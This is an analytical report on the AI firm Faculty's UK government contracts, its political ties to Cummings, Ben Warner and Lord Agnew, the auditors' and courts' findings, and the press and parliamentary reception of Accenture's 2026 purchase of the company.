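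The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against censorship, objected to the platform because of the unit behind it, which had drawn criticism for keeping files on journalists, academics and MPs who challenged the government's account of the pandemic. DSIT replied that the platform looked only for posts that threatened national security or public safety, and that the trial was focusing on foreign interference in elections. According to the Free Speech Union, documents obtained by Big Brother Watch showed that the government had reserved the right to use the platform for other purposes.

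Outsiders cannot easily check how wide those purposes are. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request listed two contracts with Faculty and four amendments, but withheld the initial study and the operating plan in full. The department argued that hostile states could use the details to avoid detection. That is a good reason to withhold the platform's technical weaknesses, but a weaker one for withholding the rules on whose posts officials may examine.

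Faculty's role seems to have been narrower than one might conclude from the campaigners' complaint. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that Faculty developed software, while another company, the Global Strategy Network, analysed what people were posting (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)).

### Advising the government while selling to it

Marc Warner sat on the AI Council while his company, Faculty, sold AI to the government that the council advised. He had joined before Cummings reached No 10, but the objection to his commercial interest would apply under any prime minister. The council did not award contracts, but advice to use more AI would tend to increase demand for what Faculty and its competitors sold. Excluding everyone with such an interest would have deprived the council of much of its practical knowledge, so disclosure and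 a rule against advising on particular purchases would have been more sensible than a ban.

Faculty's secondments raised the same problem more directly. From 1 May to 28 June 2024, it lent a member of staff for one day a week to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary. Kyle registered this as a £36,000 donation to support research on AI policy (TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*). openDemocracy (2026) calculated that the figure implied an hourly salary of about £600, but it is better understood as the price of the service, since a consultancy charges clients much more than it pays its staff. For eight or nine days' work, £36,000 is at least £4,000 a day, more than double the rate implied by Faculty's 2020 housing contract.

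Kyle became technology secretary in July. In October, Faculty sent a mid-level employee to his department for four months. The same month, the department's AI Safety Institute awarded Faculty the £298,630 contract. There is no evidence that the employee had anything to do with the award. The government declined to tell openDemocracy what the employee worked on, and Faculty did not comment. A government spokesperson said that ministers "make no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual ethics rules applied to secondees.

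Those rules are hard to assess without knowing the person's duties. Helping officials understand a technical paper carries little risk, but someone who helps plan an AI programme may learn what the department intends to buy before other companies do.

In March 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions about Faculty. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that officials had run the procurement without ministers' involvement and that the contract had begun five months before the election (Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025)). Her answer covered only the £2.34m disinformation contract and did not mention the safety contract that the department had awarded three months after Kyle took office.

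### Revenue and the public sector's share

Faculty's turnover rose by 29 per cent to £41.73m in the year to March 2025, and it employed 372 people, according to Endole, a website that summarises company accounts. Lunden's figure of just over £53m is probably the same turnover in dollars. She also reported that the company was making a loss.

These figures do not separate public from private customers, so it is hard to tell whether Marc Warner's 2020 estimate of about 80 per cent private business still held. The five contracts from 2024 in the table above total £8.7m, which would be 21 per cent of turnover if Faculty had earned it all in the year to March 2025. That is close to the 20 per cent public share implied by Warner's estimate, but it leaves out defence. If the 70 people in the defence team brought in the company's average revenue per head, they would add nearly £8m and raise the public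 share to about 40 per cent. That is probably too high, because some of the team's customers are companies.

Press totals give a similar range. Computing put Faculty's public contracts at about £45m over three years, or £15m a year, which is 36 per cent of the latest turnover. The Morning Star's total was at least £26.6m, which would be 21 per cent if spread over three years. Warner's estimate may therefore still have been roughly right in 2025, but the defence team's growth makes a larger public-sector share more likely.

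## Did ties to Cummings and ministers help Faculty win contracts?

Faculty had political ties, but no public evidence shows that they won it a contract. Outsiders can't rule it out, because departments kept poor records of some awards. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found no evidence in its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that ministers had taken part in the awards it examined. It also looked at three of Faculty's pandemic contracts and found no record of why officials had chosen the company for the largest.

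Critics have claimed, often without separating the three, that someone with influence over a decision had a private reason to favour Faculty (a conflict of interest), that the awards looked improper, and that a tie won Faculty work it would otherwise have lost. The third claim is the most serious, and the first two can be true without it. A minister can own shares in a supplier but take no part in its contracts, and a company whose award looks suspicious might have won without any ties.

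### Dynamic Maps

In July 2020 the Guardian reported that Cummings's private consultancy, Dynamic Maps, had paid Faculty almost £260,000 over 2018 and 2019, more than twice what Vote Leave paid. A year later Williams still described the work as unexplained, and no explanation appears to have come out since. According to Byline Times, Faculty insisted that neither Cummings nor the government had given it preferential treatment.

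Cummings was paying Faculty, whereas in a typical conflict of interest the supplier pays the official, who then has a reason to return the favour. The payments alone therefore gave him no financial reason to send Faculty public money. He would have had one if Dynamic Maps part-owned whatever Faculty built, or if Faculty still owed Dynamic Maps work when he entered No 10 in July 2019. There is no evidence of either, but even a short description of the project might have ruled out both. The reported figures also don't show whether any payments came after he took office.

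The payments show that Cummings and Faculty kept working together after the referendum. He had hired the company twice and evidently thought well of it, which gave him an innocent reason to recommend it. Even if he sincerely believed Faculty was the best choice, his familiarity with it would still have given it an advantage over rivals he had never heard of.

### Ben Warner and Hanbury

Ben Warner joined No 10 in December 2019, three months after he left Faculty, the company his brother runs. His job was to promote the use of analysis and technology across government, and Faculty sells both. While at Faculty, he had helped write the government's guide to using AI in the public sector, according to his statement to the pandemic inquiry.

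Marc Warner told the inquiry that the relationship was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy, but that he had disclosed it anyway, informally as soon as he started work on the pandemic and formally on 1 April 2020. NHSX's £2.33m contract with Faculty began that day. Officials may have asked for the formal disclosure as part of the paperwork, or the dates may coincide by chance. If the informal disclosure was only spoken, an auditor would have found no written record of the relationship from the weeks when officials were deciding on the award.

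Ben Warner probably had little to do with Faculty's first NHSX contract. NHSX chose Faculty in January, and by his account he spent much of that month working on the decision whether to build the High Speed 2 railway. He had more opportunity to help from March, when both brothers were working on the pandemic, but there is no evidence that he took part in awarding any of the contracts. He could also have helped the company unintentionally, by persuading officials that they needed more data scientists.

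Ben Warner had another connection to the Vote Leave campaign. He spent three months doing polling work at Hanbury Strategy, whose co-founder had worked for the campaign. But Hanbury had no power to award government contracts, and any conflict from his time there was more likely to be over polling. No 10 had planned for him to improve its use of polling data, which might have given him a say over work that Hanbury wanted. He says the plan was dropped because of the pandemic.

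### The ministers' shares

Lord Agnew owned Faculty shares worth about £90,000, which he had bought in 2016, according to the Guardian. In February 2020 he became a minister at the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. He oversaw the Government Digital Service and was responsible for supporting procurement across government. He had declared the shares in the House of Lords register. When critics called for his resignation, the government replied that he had followed "appropriate procedures".

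The relevant contracts are the pandemic ones from spring 2020, when Agnew held both the shares and the procurement brief. Some critics got the dates wrong. The New World noted that the Government Digital Service, which Agnew oversaw, had worked on the £250,000 review of AI in government, but the culture department awarded that contract in December 2018, when he was a schools minister.

Agnew gave up his interest on 23 August 2020, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020). Press reports in early September said he had moved the shares into a blind trust, in which an owner gives up control but keeps the financial benefit. A blind trust works best with investments the trustee can easily sell, because the owner soon no longer knows what he owns. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so Agnew could reasonably have guessed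 that he still had a stake in Faculty.

Agnew's stake was small. Investors valued the company at £80m in 2019 (Armitage, 2020, *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm*). If the £90,000 figure reflects that valuation, he owned about 0.11 per cent. Even if £3m of pandemic contracts had raised the company's value by the same amount, he would have gained about £3,400. It is hard to believe that he would have risked his career for that. But his stake could still weaken public confidence, which also depends on people being able to see that ministers have no stake in the companies the government hires.

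Lord Nash, a former Conservative schools minister, was also an investor. Former ministers have no formal say over contracts, though they may know people who do. His shareholding shows that Faculty had well-connected owners, but it alone is weak evidence of a conflict of interest.

### The Guardian's stake

The Guardian led the reporting on these ties, and its owner also had a financial interest in Faculty. The Scott Trust, the Guardian's ultimate owner, is the only investor in GMG Ventures, which put about £1.3m into the company in 2019. Armitage reported that GMG Ventures bought 931,047 shares at around £1.47 each, which comes to £1.37m, or about 1.7 per cent of the company. This stake was worth more than 14 times as much as Agnew's.

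GMG Ventures said an investment committee independent of the newspaper's editors governed its strategy. The Guardian said its journalism was "free of any commercial consideration", and it disclosed the stake at the end of its critical stories. Carole Cadwalladr, who had first identified Faculty as Vote Leave's contractor, said publicly that she did not know why the fund had invested.

The Guardian's stake in Faculty is not a good reason to doubt its coverage. Anyone trying to protect the investment would have preferred gentler stories, or none, since bad publicity could have lost Faculty contracts. The Guardian's case shows that an organisation can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. The same may be true of Agnew, so evidence of a shareholding can't settle whether it changed anything.

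### The executive on the board

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired Faculty in March 2020 for its study of bias in algorithms, while a Faculty executive sat on the Centre's board. This was a clearer conflict of interest than Agnew's, because the executive worked for the supplier and helped run the body buying from it.

Faculty said he had recused himself from the decision. Recusal is the usual remedy, and the competition was open, with three other bidders. But a board member may learn what an organisation wants to buy, and roughly what it can afford, months before it advertises the work, and recusal does not remove that advantage. The Centre could have reduced the problem by giving all the bidders the background information its board had seen, but it is not clear whether it did.

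### What the auditors found

By 31 July 2020, departments and their agencies had awarded more than 8,600 contracts for the pandemic response, worth £18bn. The National Audit Office examined 20 of these in detail. It chose contracts that looked risky, often because the press or the public had complained about them, so its findings can't show how common the problems were across government. It also did not assess whether the contracts were good value.

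Three of the 20 were Faculty's contracts with NHSX, the housing ministry and the business department. UKAuthority's *Government awards £490m in Covid ICT contracts* reported that they were worth £3m in total and that all three were direct awards through the G-Cloud framework. This makes it less likely that, as one press report had suggested, the housing ministry ran a real competition for its £400,000 contract. According to Armitage, Faculty has always said that it won its government work through open and proper processes, but these three awards were not open, though they may have been proper.

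The National Audit Office commented on the three contracts in a note to its press release, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In two cases the buyers had no record of considering potential conflicts of interest. In the third, which Digital Health identified as the NHSX contract, the buyer had not documented why it chose Faculty. NHSX was the only one of the three buyers to have considered conflicts, and it concluded that there were none. Under G-Cloud, NHSX could buy without publishing a tender but had to document how it chose the supplier. NHSX officials said that the health department had made the award and assured the auditors that it had followed due process.

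NHSX's conclusion is hard to assess because it may have asked only whether anyone handling the purchase had a personal interest in Faculty, and the answer to that could well have been no. Under a broader definition of a conflict of interest, it should at least have noted that the brother of Faculty's chief executive advised the prime minister on data and that a minister with a procurement brief owned shares in the company. Neither fact would have ruled Faculty out, but recording both, along with the reasons for choosing the company anyway, would have made the award much easier to defend.

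The auditors' finding on ministers was more favourable. In the cases they examined where a minister had a potential conflict, the minister had properly declared the interest, and the auditors found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management". They added that the Faculty contracts would not have come to Agnew because they did not need approval from the Cabinet Office or the Treasury. The Cabinet Office's extra spending check applied only to contracts of £10m or more, and Faculty's were far smaller.

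This is good evidence that Agnew had no formal role, but weaker evidence that he had no informal influence, because a minister who mentions a company in conversation may leave no record. The finding also covers only ministers, and neither Cummings nor Ben Warner was one. The campaign group Good Law Project noticed the same gap in what the auditors wrote about Public First, another company with links to Cummings. The auditors had found no evidence that the minister, Michael Gove, was involved in its contract, but gave no similar assurance about Cummings.

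The auditors found that the ministerial code and similar codes explained how to manage conflicts of interest within one department, but not where a minister's responsibilities cross departments or where several departments buy together. Agnew's job crossed departments. An official buying data services for the housing ministry had no obvious reason to check what a Cabinet Office minister owned.

The auditors could not give assurance that the government had "adequately mitigated the increased risks" of emergency buying in all cases. So although they found no evidence that favouritism had affected Faculty's awards, they did not rule it out. Without a record of why NHSX chose Faculty, they could not test whether its reasons were good.

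The government's main defence was urgency. Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, said it had needed to secure vital supplies for frontline NHS workers and made "no apology" for that. The UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report* also stressed the worldwide shortage of protective equipment. The shortage explains why officials bought masks without a competition, since another country might have taken the stock while they compared bids. Urgency is a weaker defence of Faculty's contracts. NHSX did need to move quickly, but no foreign buyer was about to hire Faculty's data scientists, and an official would have needed less than an hour to write a paragraph explaining the choice.

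### The connected suppliers of protective equipment

The best evidence that connections affected pandemic contracts comes from protective equipment, a different market from Faculty's. Officials set up a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers' offices, MPs, peers and senior health staff. About one in ten suppliers in this lane won contracts (47 of 493), compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the ordinary lane (104 of 14,892). Some of the difference may be due to better offers, since officials thought these referrals more credible.

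In July 2026 the public inquiry into the pandemic published its findings on procurement. Its chair, Heather Hallett, found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials but said the high-priority lanes had been unfair, according to MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026). Transparency International UK (2026) quoted the report's description of the lane as "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government".

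These findings do not cover Faculty's data contracts. That part of the inquiry dealt with healthcare equipment and supplies, such as protective equipment, ventilators and tests, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026). But the findings show that connections can give a company an advantage even when everybody involved is honest, if officials deal first with the people they have heard of. If Faculty's ties helped it, they more likely did so in this way than through a secret instruction from Cummings.

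### Public First and the test of apparent bias

Under English law's test for apparent bias, a court asks whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased. The claimant doesn't have to prove actual bias, which is rarely provable. The court assumes that the observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, and knows all the relevant circumstances that have emerged by the time of the hearing, including the officials' own explanations.

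Good Law Project used this test to challenge a Cabinet Office contract with Public First, a research company run by Rachel Wolf and James Frayne, who had both worked with Cummings and become his friends. No court appears to have ruled on Faculty's awards, so this case is the closest guide to how a judge might have seen them.

*Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (Burnett, Coulson and Carr, 2022) describes how Public First got the work. On 27 February 2020 a senior official urgently wanted to know how the public understood Covid-19. Public First already had focus groups booked in Crawley that evening for another government project, so officials switched them to Covid-19. The next day Cummings strongly recommended that the company continue, and Alex Aiken, the head of government communications, agreed. Aiken also hired a second company, Britain Thinks. The parties signed a contract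 with Public First only in June and backdated it to 3 March. It allowed for up to £840,000, of which the government paid £564,393.67.

In June 2021 the High Court ruled that the award gave rise to apparent bias. Because the friendships might raise suspicion, the judge, Mrs Justice O'Farrell, thought officials needed a clear record of the objective criteria they had used to choose Public First. They had no such record and had not considered any other agency. She accepted that the emergency entitled the government to skip a competition, and she did not think the friendships alone were enough to show apparent bias.

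The Court of Appeal reversed this in January 2022, mainly because it thought her conclusions were inconsistent. It reasoned that if the law allowed the government to hire one company without considering others, a fair-minded observer could not find it suspicious that the government had done so. The court refused to create a "procurement regime-light" for emergencies. It also thought the judge had been wrong to reject the officials' evidence. One official had testified that only two companies had the scale and expertise for the work, and that both were already working for the government. The court held that officials did not have to record such reasons at the time.

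The judges also doubted whether the rules on apparent bias applied at all. Courts had developed them for people who decide between competing claims, such as judges and planning committees, and a minister who simply hires a company is not obviously doing that. The judges did not have to settle the issue because the claim failed anyway.

Cummings welcomed the ruling, saying the court had "seen sense and said I behaved lawfully", according to The Independent's *Appeal court overturns ‘unlawful’ ruling over Covid contract for Cummings friends*. The Supreme Court later refused to hear a further appeal. According to Good Law Project's *Michael Gove let off the hook after awarding £840,000 pandemic contract* (2022), the court thought the case raised no point of general public importance and referred to the emergency, but it did not call the argument hopeless.

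The Court of Appeal did not rule out that Cummings's friendship made a difference. His strong recommendation came just before Aiken's decision and may well have influenced it. The court reasoned that an adviser may recommend people he knows, and that officials may listen to him if they have good reasons of their own. A personal tie can therefore help a company win work without making the award unlawful.

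### How far the ruling helps Faculty

Some of the court's reasoning would apply to Faculty. By 1 April 2020 the company had spent four weeks on the NHS's pandemic data, so officials could say that a new supplier would take too long to catch up, as they had said about Public First. There is also no public evidence that Cummings recommended Faculty to NHSX, so in that respect a claim about Faculty would have been weaker than the failed claim about Public First.

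A challenge to Faculty's contract might have been stronger in another respect. The government hired Public First under emergency rules that did not require officials to compare it with other firms, but it hired Faculty through G-Cloud, which required them to document their choice. A judge could therefore have criticised NHSX's missing record without creating a new duty. But a breach of G-Cloud's rules is not the same as apparent bias, and officials could still have explained their reasons in court. If those explanations were credible, the challenge would probably have failed.

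Regulation 24 of the 2015 procurement regulations also required buyers to take appropriate steps to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest. These included any financial or personal interest that people might see as compromising a staff member's impartiality, which seems to include having a brother who runs the supplier. But the rule applied only to the buyer's own staff and those of any firm handling the purchase for it. Ben Warner worked at No 10, while the health department and the housing ministry bought Faculty's services. On a narrow reading, the rule didn't cover him or Cummings, even if they influenced the purchases.

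### Did a tie change an award?

If Cummings helped Faculty from inside government, its contracts might look different while he was there. The table compares the stated values of Faculty's main contracts before, during and after that period.

| Period | Main contracts | Won in open competition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to July 2019 | £0.85m | £0.25m | 29% |
| July 2019 to November 2020 | £4.26m | £0.13m | 3% |
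| November 2020 to August 2021 | £4.51m | £2.38m | 53% |

The middle row counts both NHSX contracts. If the larger one replaced the smaller, the total falls to £3.33m and the share rises to 4 per cent. With so few contracts, a single award can change these percentages a great deal.

The pandemic would have produced much the same pattern without Cummings, though it is also the pattern one would expect if he had helped Faculty to avoid competition. Buyers across government used competition for less than £0.2bn of the £17.3bn in new pandemic contracts, or about 1 per cent. Most of the £17.3bn went on protective equipment, so the comparison is rough, but Faculty's 3 or 4 per cent is not unusual for the time.

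The pandemic can't explain awards that came before it. In August 2019, a month after Cummings arrived, the Cabinet Office hired Faculty for £95,000 through a framework. No 10 is part of the Cabinet Office, so this is formally the contract closest to him. It was also among the smallest, and departments routinely buy a few analysts' time this way. NHSX's first contract is more significant because it was much larger and NHSX chose Faculty before the emergency. The company says it beat competitors. The competitors' names and scores would be better evidence than anything now public.

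Faculty won government contracts before Cummings entered No 10 in July 2019, and Marc Warner cites them when he denies that the company received preferential treatment. Its work on the Islamic State video detector and the AI review had already made it a credible supplier. But its early government work was on a smaller scale, and Faculty may have won some contracts on merit and still had help with others.

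Rival bids are better evidence, because they show that someone else wanted the work and that officials had to compare offers, as they did for the bias study and the online harms project. A buyer can still favour a company by writing the requirements to suit it or by marking its bid generously on quality. No losing bidder appears to have sued over either award, which is mildly reassuring, though companies that hope to sell to the government again have good reason not to sue it.

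Faculty also kept winning contracts after Cummings left. It won its largest open competition two months later, and by 2022 it was winning more contracts a year than it had in 2020. If he had been the main reason for its success, it would probably have won fewer. But officials can take months to prepare an award, so they may have started preparing those of December 2020 and January 2021 while he was still there. The pandemic work also gave Faculty experience, contacts and a reputation that helped it compete later. If a tie did help it win an early contract, some of that advantage would have lasted long after Cummings left.

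A tie is more likely to have affected the £2.33m NHSX contract than any other award. It was the largest of Cummings's time in No 10, and the buyer kept no record of its reasons for the award. Accounts also differ on how Faculty began working on the pandemic. Williams reported that Downing Street enlisted it to build the dashboard. Marc Warner told the inquiry that he and colleagues met Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, on 3 March to ask whether he wanted more help, and that Gould asked them to start in earnest.

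Warner says Faculty got the pandemic work because it was already NHSX's contractor and offered its services at the right time, while Williams says No 10 had a part in choosing it. Both accounts could be true if Downing Street asked for a dashboard and NHSX turned to the data scientists it already had. By the time officials awarded the larger contract, replacing Faculty would have meant bringing in a new team during the first wave. If Cummings's support mattered, it was probably in early March, when the government was deciding whom to ask for help and officials would have had no contract award to document.

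Cummings's strong recommendation of Public First became public because someone sued and the government had to explain its decision to the court. No court case has forced officials to disclose how they chose Faculty, so the lack of any known recommendation is weaker evidence in the company's favour than it would be if one had.

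## How was Accenture's purchase received, and how much did Vote Leave matter?

Investors and most business reporters treated the sale as a success for a British start-up, and Vote Leave was a small part of the coverage. Of the 15 reports compared below, two had Vote Leave in the headline and at least two more mentioned it further down. Accenture's shares rose slightly on the news. A question in the House of Lords was about keeping AI companies in Britain, not Faculty's political ties. There is no sign that those ties lowered the price or delayed the deal, though a lower price would be hard to detect from outside.

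### The terms of the deal

Accenture agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026 and completed the purchase on 16 March. About 400 staff moved to Accenture. Marc Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its global management committee, while remaining Faculty's chief executive. Accenture had been the preferred partner for installing Faculty's Frontier software since late 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. The two companies were already using Frontier to help drug companies such as Novartis plan clinical trials. Computer Weekly reported that Accenture also took over Faculty's Fellowship and planned to extend it to its own staff and its clients worldwide.

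The companies did not disclose the price, and the figure of more than $1bn (about £740m) comes from two investors. Mark Beith of Apax spoke of Faculty "becoming a unicorn", the industry term for a private technology company worth over $1bn. Alan Hudson of the venture capital firm Mercuri called it "the first UK tech unicorn of 2026" on LinkedIn, according to BusinessCloud (2026). Both men were in a position to know the terms but also had a reason to publicise a high figure, because venture funds use successful sales to attract money for their next fund. The total may include payments that depend on Faculty's later results or on staff staying, which are common in such deals. TechRound (2026) called the deal the largest acquisition so far of a privately held British AI company, but that ranking depends on the same undisclosed price.

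Accenture paid £740m for Faculty, almost 18 times the start-up's annual revenue of £41.7m, while Accenture's own market value was a little over twice its annual revenue. Faculty had made a pre-tax loss of £3.8m in the year to March 2025, according to Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026). The Stack reported that Accenture had spent $374m on six companies in the previous quarter and planned to spend $3bn on acquisitions over the financial year. Faculty alone would account for about a third of that budget.

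City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* judged that the takeover was even more about people than products. This seems doubtful, because Accenture already had around 77,000 AI and data professionals, and Faculty's staff added about 0.5% to that number, at about £1.85m each. Warner and a few colleagues may have been worth far more than the average to Accenture, but the company gave its shareholders a different reason for the purchase. Accenture's *second quarter fiscal 2026 conference call transcript* (2026) describes Faculty as a way to expand into areas of unmet demand "with non-FTE revenue".

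FTE stands for full-time equivalent, and non-FTE revenue is income that does not depend on how many people a consultancy can bill for. Accenture needs staff for every extra day of advice it sells, but it can sell another Frontier licence with much less extra labour. The price of 18 times Faculty's 2025 revenue could turn out to be low if many of Accenture's clients buy the software, but it will be hard to justify if they mainly want Faculty's scientists.

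### How often did reports mention Vote Leave?

Fourteen of the reports in the table cover the January agreement, and Research Live's *Accenture’s acquisition of Faculty complete* covers the completion in March. The Financial Times and Times headlines come from Faculty's *Newsroom*, a list of press coverage on the company's website. The Register's headline comes from Briefly's extract, *Accenture to buy Palantir rival, UK-based Faculty*. The table also includes Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026) and ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption*.

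AllMind AI's *Vote Leave-linked AI firm sold in £740m deal*, a summary for investors, does not name the original publisher, and several searches did not find it.

| Outlet | Headline, or opening words where marked * | Vote Leave or Cummings? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | Accenture acquires UK AI firm linked to Vote Leave campaign | Vote Leave in the headline, Cummings in the line below it, both in the text |
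| Unidentified, on AllMind AI | Vote Leave-linked AI firm sold in £740m deal | Vote Leave in the headline |
| Tech.eu | UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture | Vote Leave in the second paragraph |
| City AM | Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy | Vote Leave near the end |
| Financial Times | Accenture buys UK AI start-up Faculty in $1bn deal | Neither in the headline |
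| The Times | Accenture buys British AI start-up in $1bn deal | Neither in the headline |
| Bloomberg | Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push | Neither in the headline or opening |
| The Register | Accenture to buy Palantir rival, UK-based Faculty | Neither in the headline or extract |
| Research Live | Accenture's acquisition of Faculty complete | Neither in the headline or opening |
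| Consultancy.uk | Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot | Neither |
| BusinessCloud | Faculty has become the first tech unicorn of 2026* | Neither |
| The Stack | Accenture buys AI firm Faculty, appoints boss its CTO | Neither |
| ITPro | Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption | Neither |
| TechRound | A London based AI startup founded by University College London graduates* | Neither |
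| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal | Neither |

Five of the entries cover only part of an article, and the rest of some of those articles may well mention Vote Leave. So between four and nine of the 15 reports mention it. The sample is small and not random. Most of it comes from trade publications, and Faculty chose which headlines to list in its newsroom. That list includes neither of the two headlines that name Vote Leave, although it includes a few less flattering ones, such as an article on the perils of military technology.

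Two searches for a Guardian report of the sale and one for a BBC report found nothing. This is weak evidence that neither covered it, since searches miss articles and the unidentified headline could belong to either. It would be notable if the Guardian had not covered the sale, because it had led the reporting on Faculty in 2020.

### A line of background

Computer Weekly gave Vote Leave the most space. It described Faculty as the company behind Cummings's data strategy and recalled that the Guardian had called it "the Vote Leave AI firm". It wrongly described Cummings as Johnson's former chief of staff; he had been Johnson's chief adviser. Tech.eu gave the campaign half a sentence. City AM said the referendum work and government contracts had kept Faculty "in the public eye".

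None of these three articles mentioned Lord Agnew's shares, Ben Warner's job at No 10, the payments from Dynamic Maps or NHSX's missing record of why it chose Faculty, and neither did the six reports marked "Neither". Even the reporters who brought up Vote Leave treated it as part of the company's history and did not revive the argument over how Faculty had won public contracts.

In 2020, by contrast, The Week and The New European (now The New World) put Vote Leave or Cummings in headlines about Faculty's contracts. This seems to have become less common well before the sale, since Computing's headline about the education contract in 2024 mentioned neither.

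The most likely explanation is that the story had changed. In 2020 journalists asked whether a company with friends in government was getting public money unfairly. In 2026 Accenture was spending its own money, Cummings had been out of Downing Street for five years, and a Labour government was among Faculty's customers. Business and technology reporters also covered the sale, and they often write up an acquisition within hours from the companies' announcement. Seven of the nine articles just discussed quoted the same remark by Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, about bringing "trusted, advanced AI" to clients. Articles written this way usually omit whatever the announcement omits, whether or not the reporter thinks it matters.

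Bloomberg and The Register compared Faculty with Palantir instead. The Register's point was commercial, though Palantir's name also has political associations in Britain. Boris Evelson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Register that the purchase made Accenture a more direct competitor to Palantir, and that Accenture and McKinsey both hoped to capture some of the money going to Palantir in 2026. Accenture and Palantir were partners at the time. On this view, Accenture wanted its own product to offer clients who might otherwise buy Palantir's.

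### What the companies and investors stressed

In its announcement, Apax praised Faculty's recruitment of scientists, its growth since 2021 and its role as OpenAI's "first global technical partner". It did not mention Vote Leave, the Islamic State video detector or Faculty's defence work. Apax included a statement from Marc Warner, who spoke of a world in which safe AI benefits humanity. Some of the trade press also wrote about AI safety. IT Brief New Zealand expected Faculty's methods to influence how large companies handle it, now that Faculty was part of a consultancy with clients in many industries.

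Sellers rarely advertise an old controversy, so the omission is weak evidence of whether it had worried them. Apax's £30m investment in May 2021 is better evidence. It followed a year of critical articles about Faculty's contracts, so at least one large investor was not put off by the political link.

The announcement mentioned the pandemic work only as a credential. Apax said the NHS had used the Early Warning System "to accurately predict patient demand" and to allocate critical care "optimally". BusinessCloud repeated the passage almost word for word, and several other outlets paraphrased it. No independent evaluation of the forecasts appears to exist, and none of the nine articles questioned the claim. This lack of scrutiny probably helped Faculty more than the silence about Vote Leave did, because a buyer would care more about whether the forecasts worked than about a £114,000 job from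 2016.

### Accenture's shares

AllMind AI reported that Accenture's shares rose by about 2 per cent on the news. Accenture was worth around $160bn, so the rise added about $3.2bn to its value, more than three times the reported price of Faculty. Investors were probably responding to what the deal suggested about Accenture's strategy, or to other news that day, because otherwise they must have thought Faculty was worth more than $4bn to Accenture.

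On the same page, AllMind AI gave the only estimate of how Faculty's political past might harm the company. It put the chance of a regulatory or political backlash over the following six to twelve months at 5 to 15 per cent, because of the Vote Leave links and the NHS contracts, and predicted reviews of Faculty's public contracts. AllMind AI did not explain how it reached these numbers, so they deserve little weight. No such review has come to light. Faculty won places on three government frameworks in July 2026, which suggests public buyers were still willing to consider it, though a place on a framework does not guarantee work.

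Accenture's shares fell by a record 20 per cent in June, when it agreed to spend $4.18bn on three cybersecurity companies. Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*, attributed the fall to fears that AI is disrupting consulting, a threat Accenture had bought Faculty to help it meet. The fall shows that investors doubted whether Accenture could cope, but Faculty is too small a part of the business for the fall to reflect their view of it. There is also no reason to connect the fall with Vote Leave.

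### The question in the Lords

On 8 January, two days after the announcement, a member of the House of Lords asked the government what the purchase meant for its strategy to support domestic AI innovation and "retain high-growth AI companies in Britain". Parallel Parliament's *Accenture* (2026) records the question and answer. The question was closer to the objection that the sale put technology used by the British state under foreign control than to concerns about Vote Leave, Cummings or the pandemic contracts, which it did not mention.

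Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 22 January. She called Faculty "an excellent example" of a British start-up that had followed its vision and succeeded worldwide. She then described a new scheme, backed by up to £100m, in which the government promises to be the first customer for British start-ups that make AI hardware.

The reply did not include the assessment the peer had asked for. The scheme would not have helped to keep Faculty independent, because Faculty sells software and advice, not hardware. The government had also been its customer for about ten years already. Early orders can help a new company survive, but promising them gives the owners of an established company no particular reason to turn down $1bn.

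Party politics may partly explain why nobody seems to have used the sale to reopen the old dispute in Parliament. The Conservatives had little to gain from reminding people that Faculty had worked for Vote Leave and that their own ministers had held shares in it. Labour was itself buying from Faculty, and Peter Kyle had accepted the company's help while the party was in opposition. This is an inference, and a single written question is little evidence of what MPs and peers thought.

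### Cummings and the critics of 2020

There is no known comment by Cummings on the sale, but he publishes much of his writing for paying subscribers and could have discussed it there. He praised Marc Warner warmly to MPs in 2021, so he may well have been pleased.

Foxglove, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, which had all criticised Faculty's pandemic work, do not appear to have commented on the sale. This does not imply approval, since they had objected to secret contracts, redactions and the use of personal data, and a change of owner does not settle any of those complaints. By 2026 the contracts were also more than five years old, and campaign groups with small staffs tend to concentrate on decisions they can still change. openDemocracy did write about Faculty again in 2026, reporting on the company's secondments to Kyle and his department.

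### What politically connected shareholders may have gained

Lord Agnew's £90,000 of shares probably made up about 0.11 per cent of Faculty in 2020, and the same fraction of £740m would be about £830,000. His actual share of the sale would have been smaller, because Faculty issued new shares to later investors and probably to staff. A rough estimate is

$$\text{proceeds} = s\,(1-d)\,P$$

where $s$ is the original stake, $d$ is the fraction by which later share issues reduced it, and $P$ is the price. With an invented but plausible $d$ of 30 per cent, Agnew's shares would have brought in about £580,000.

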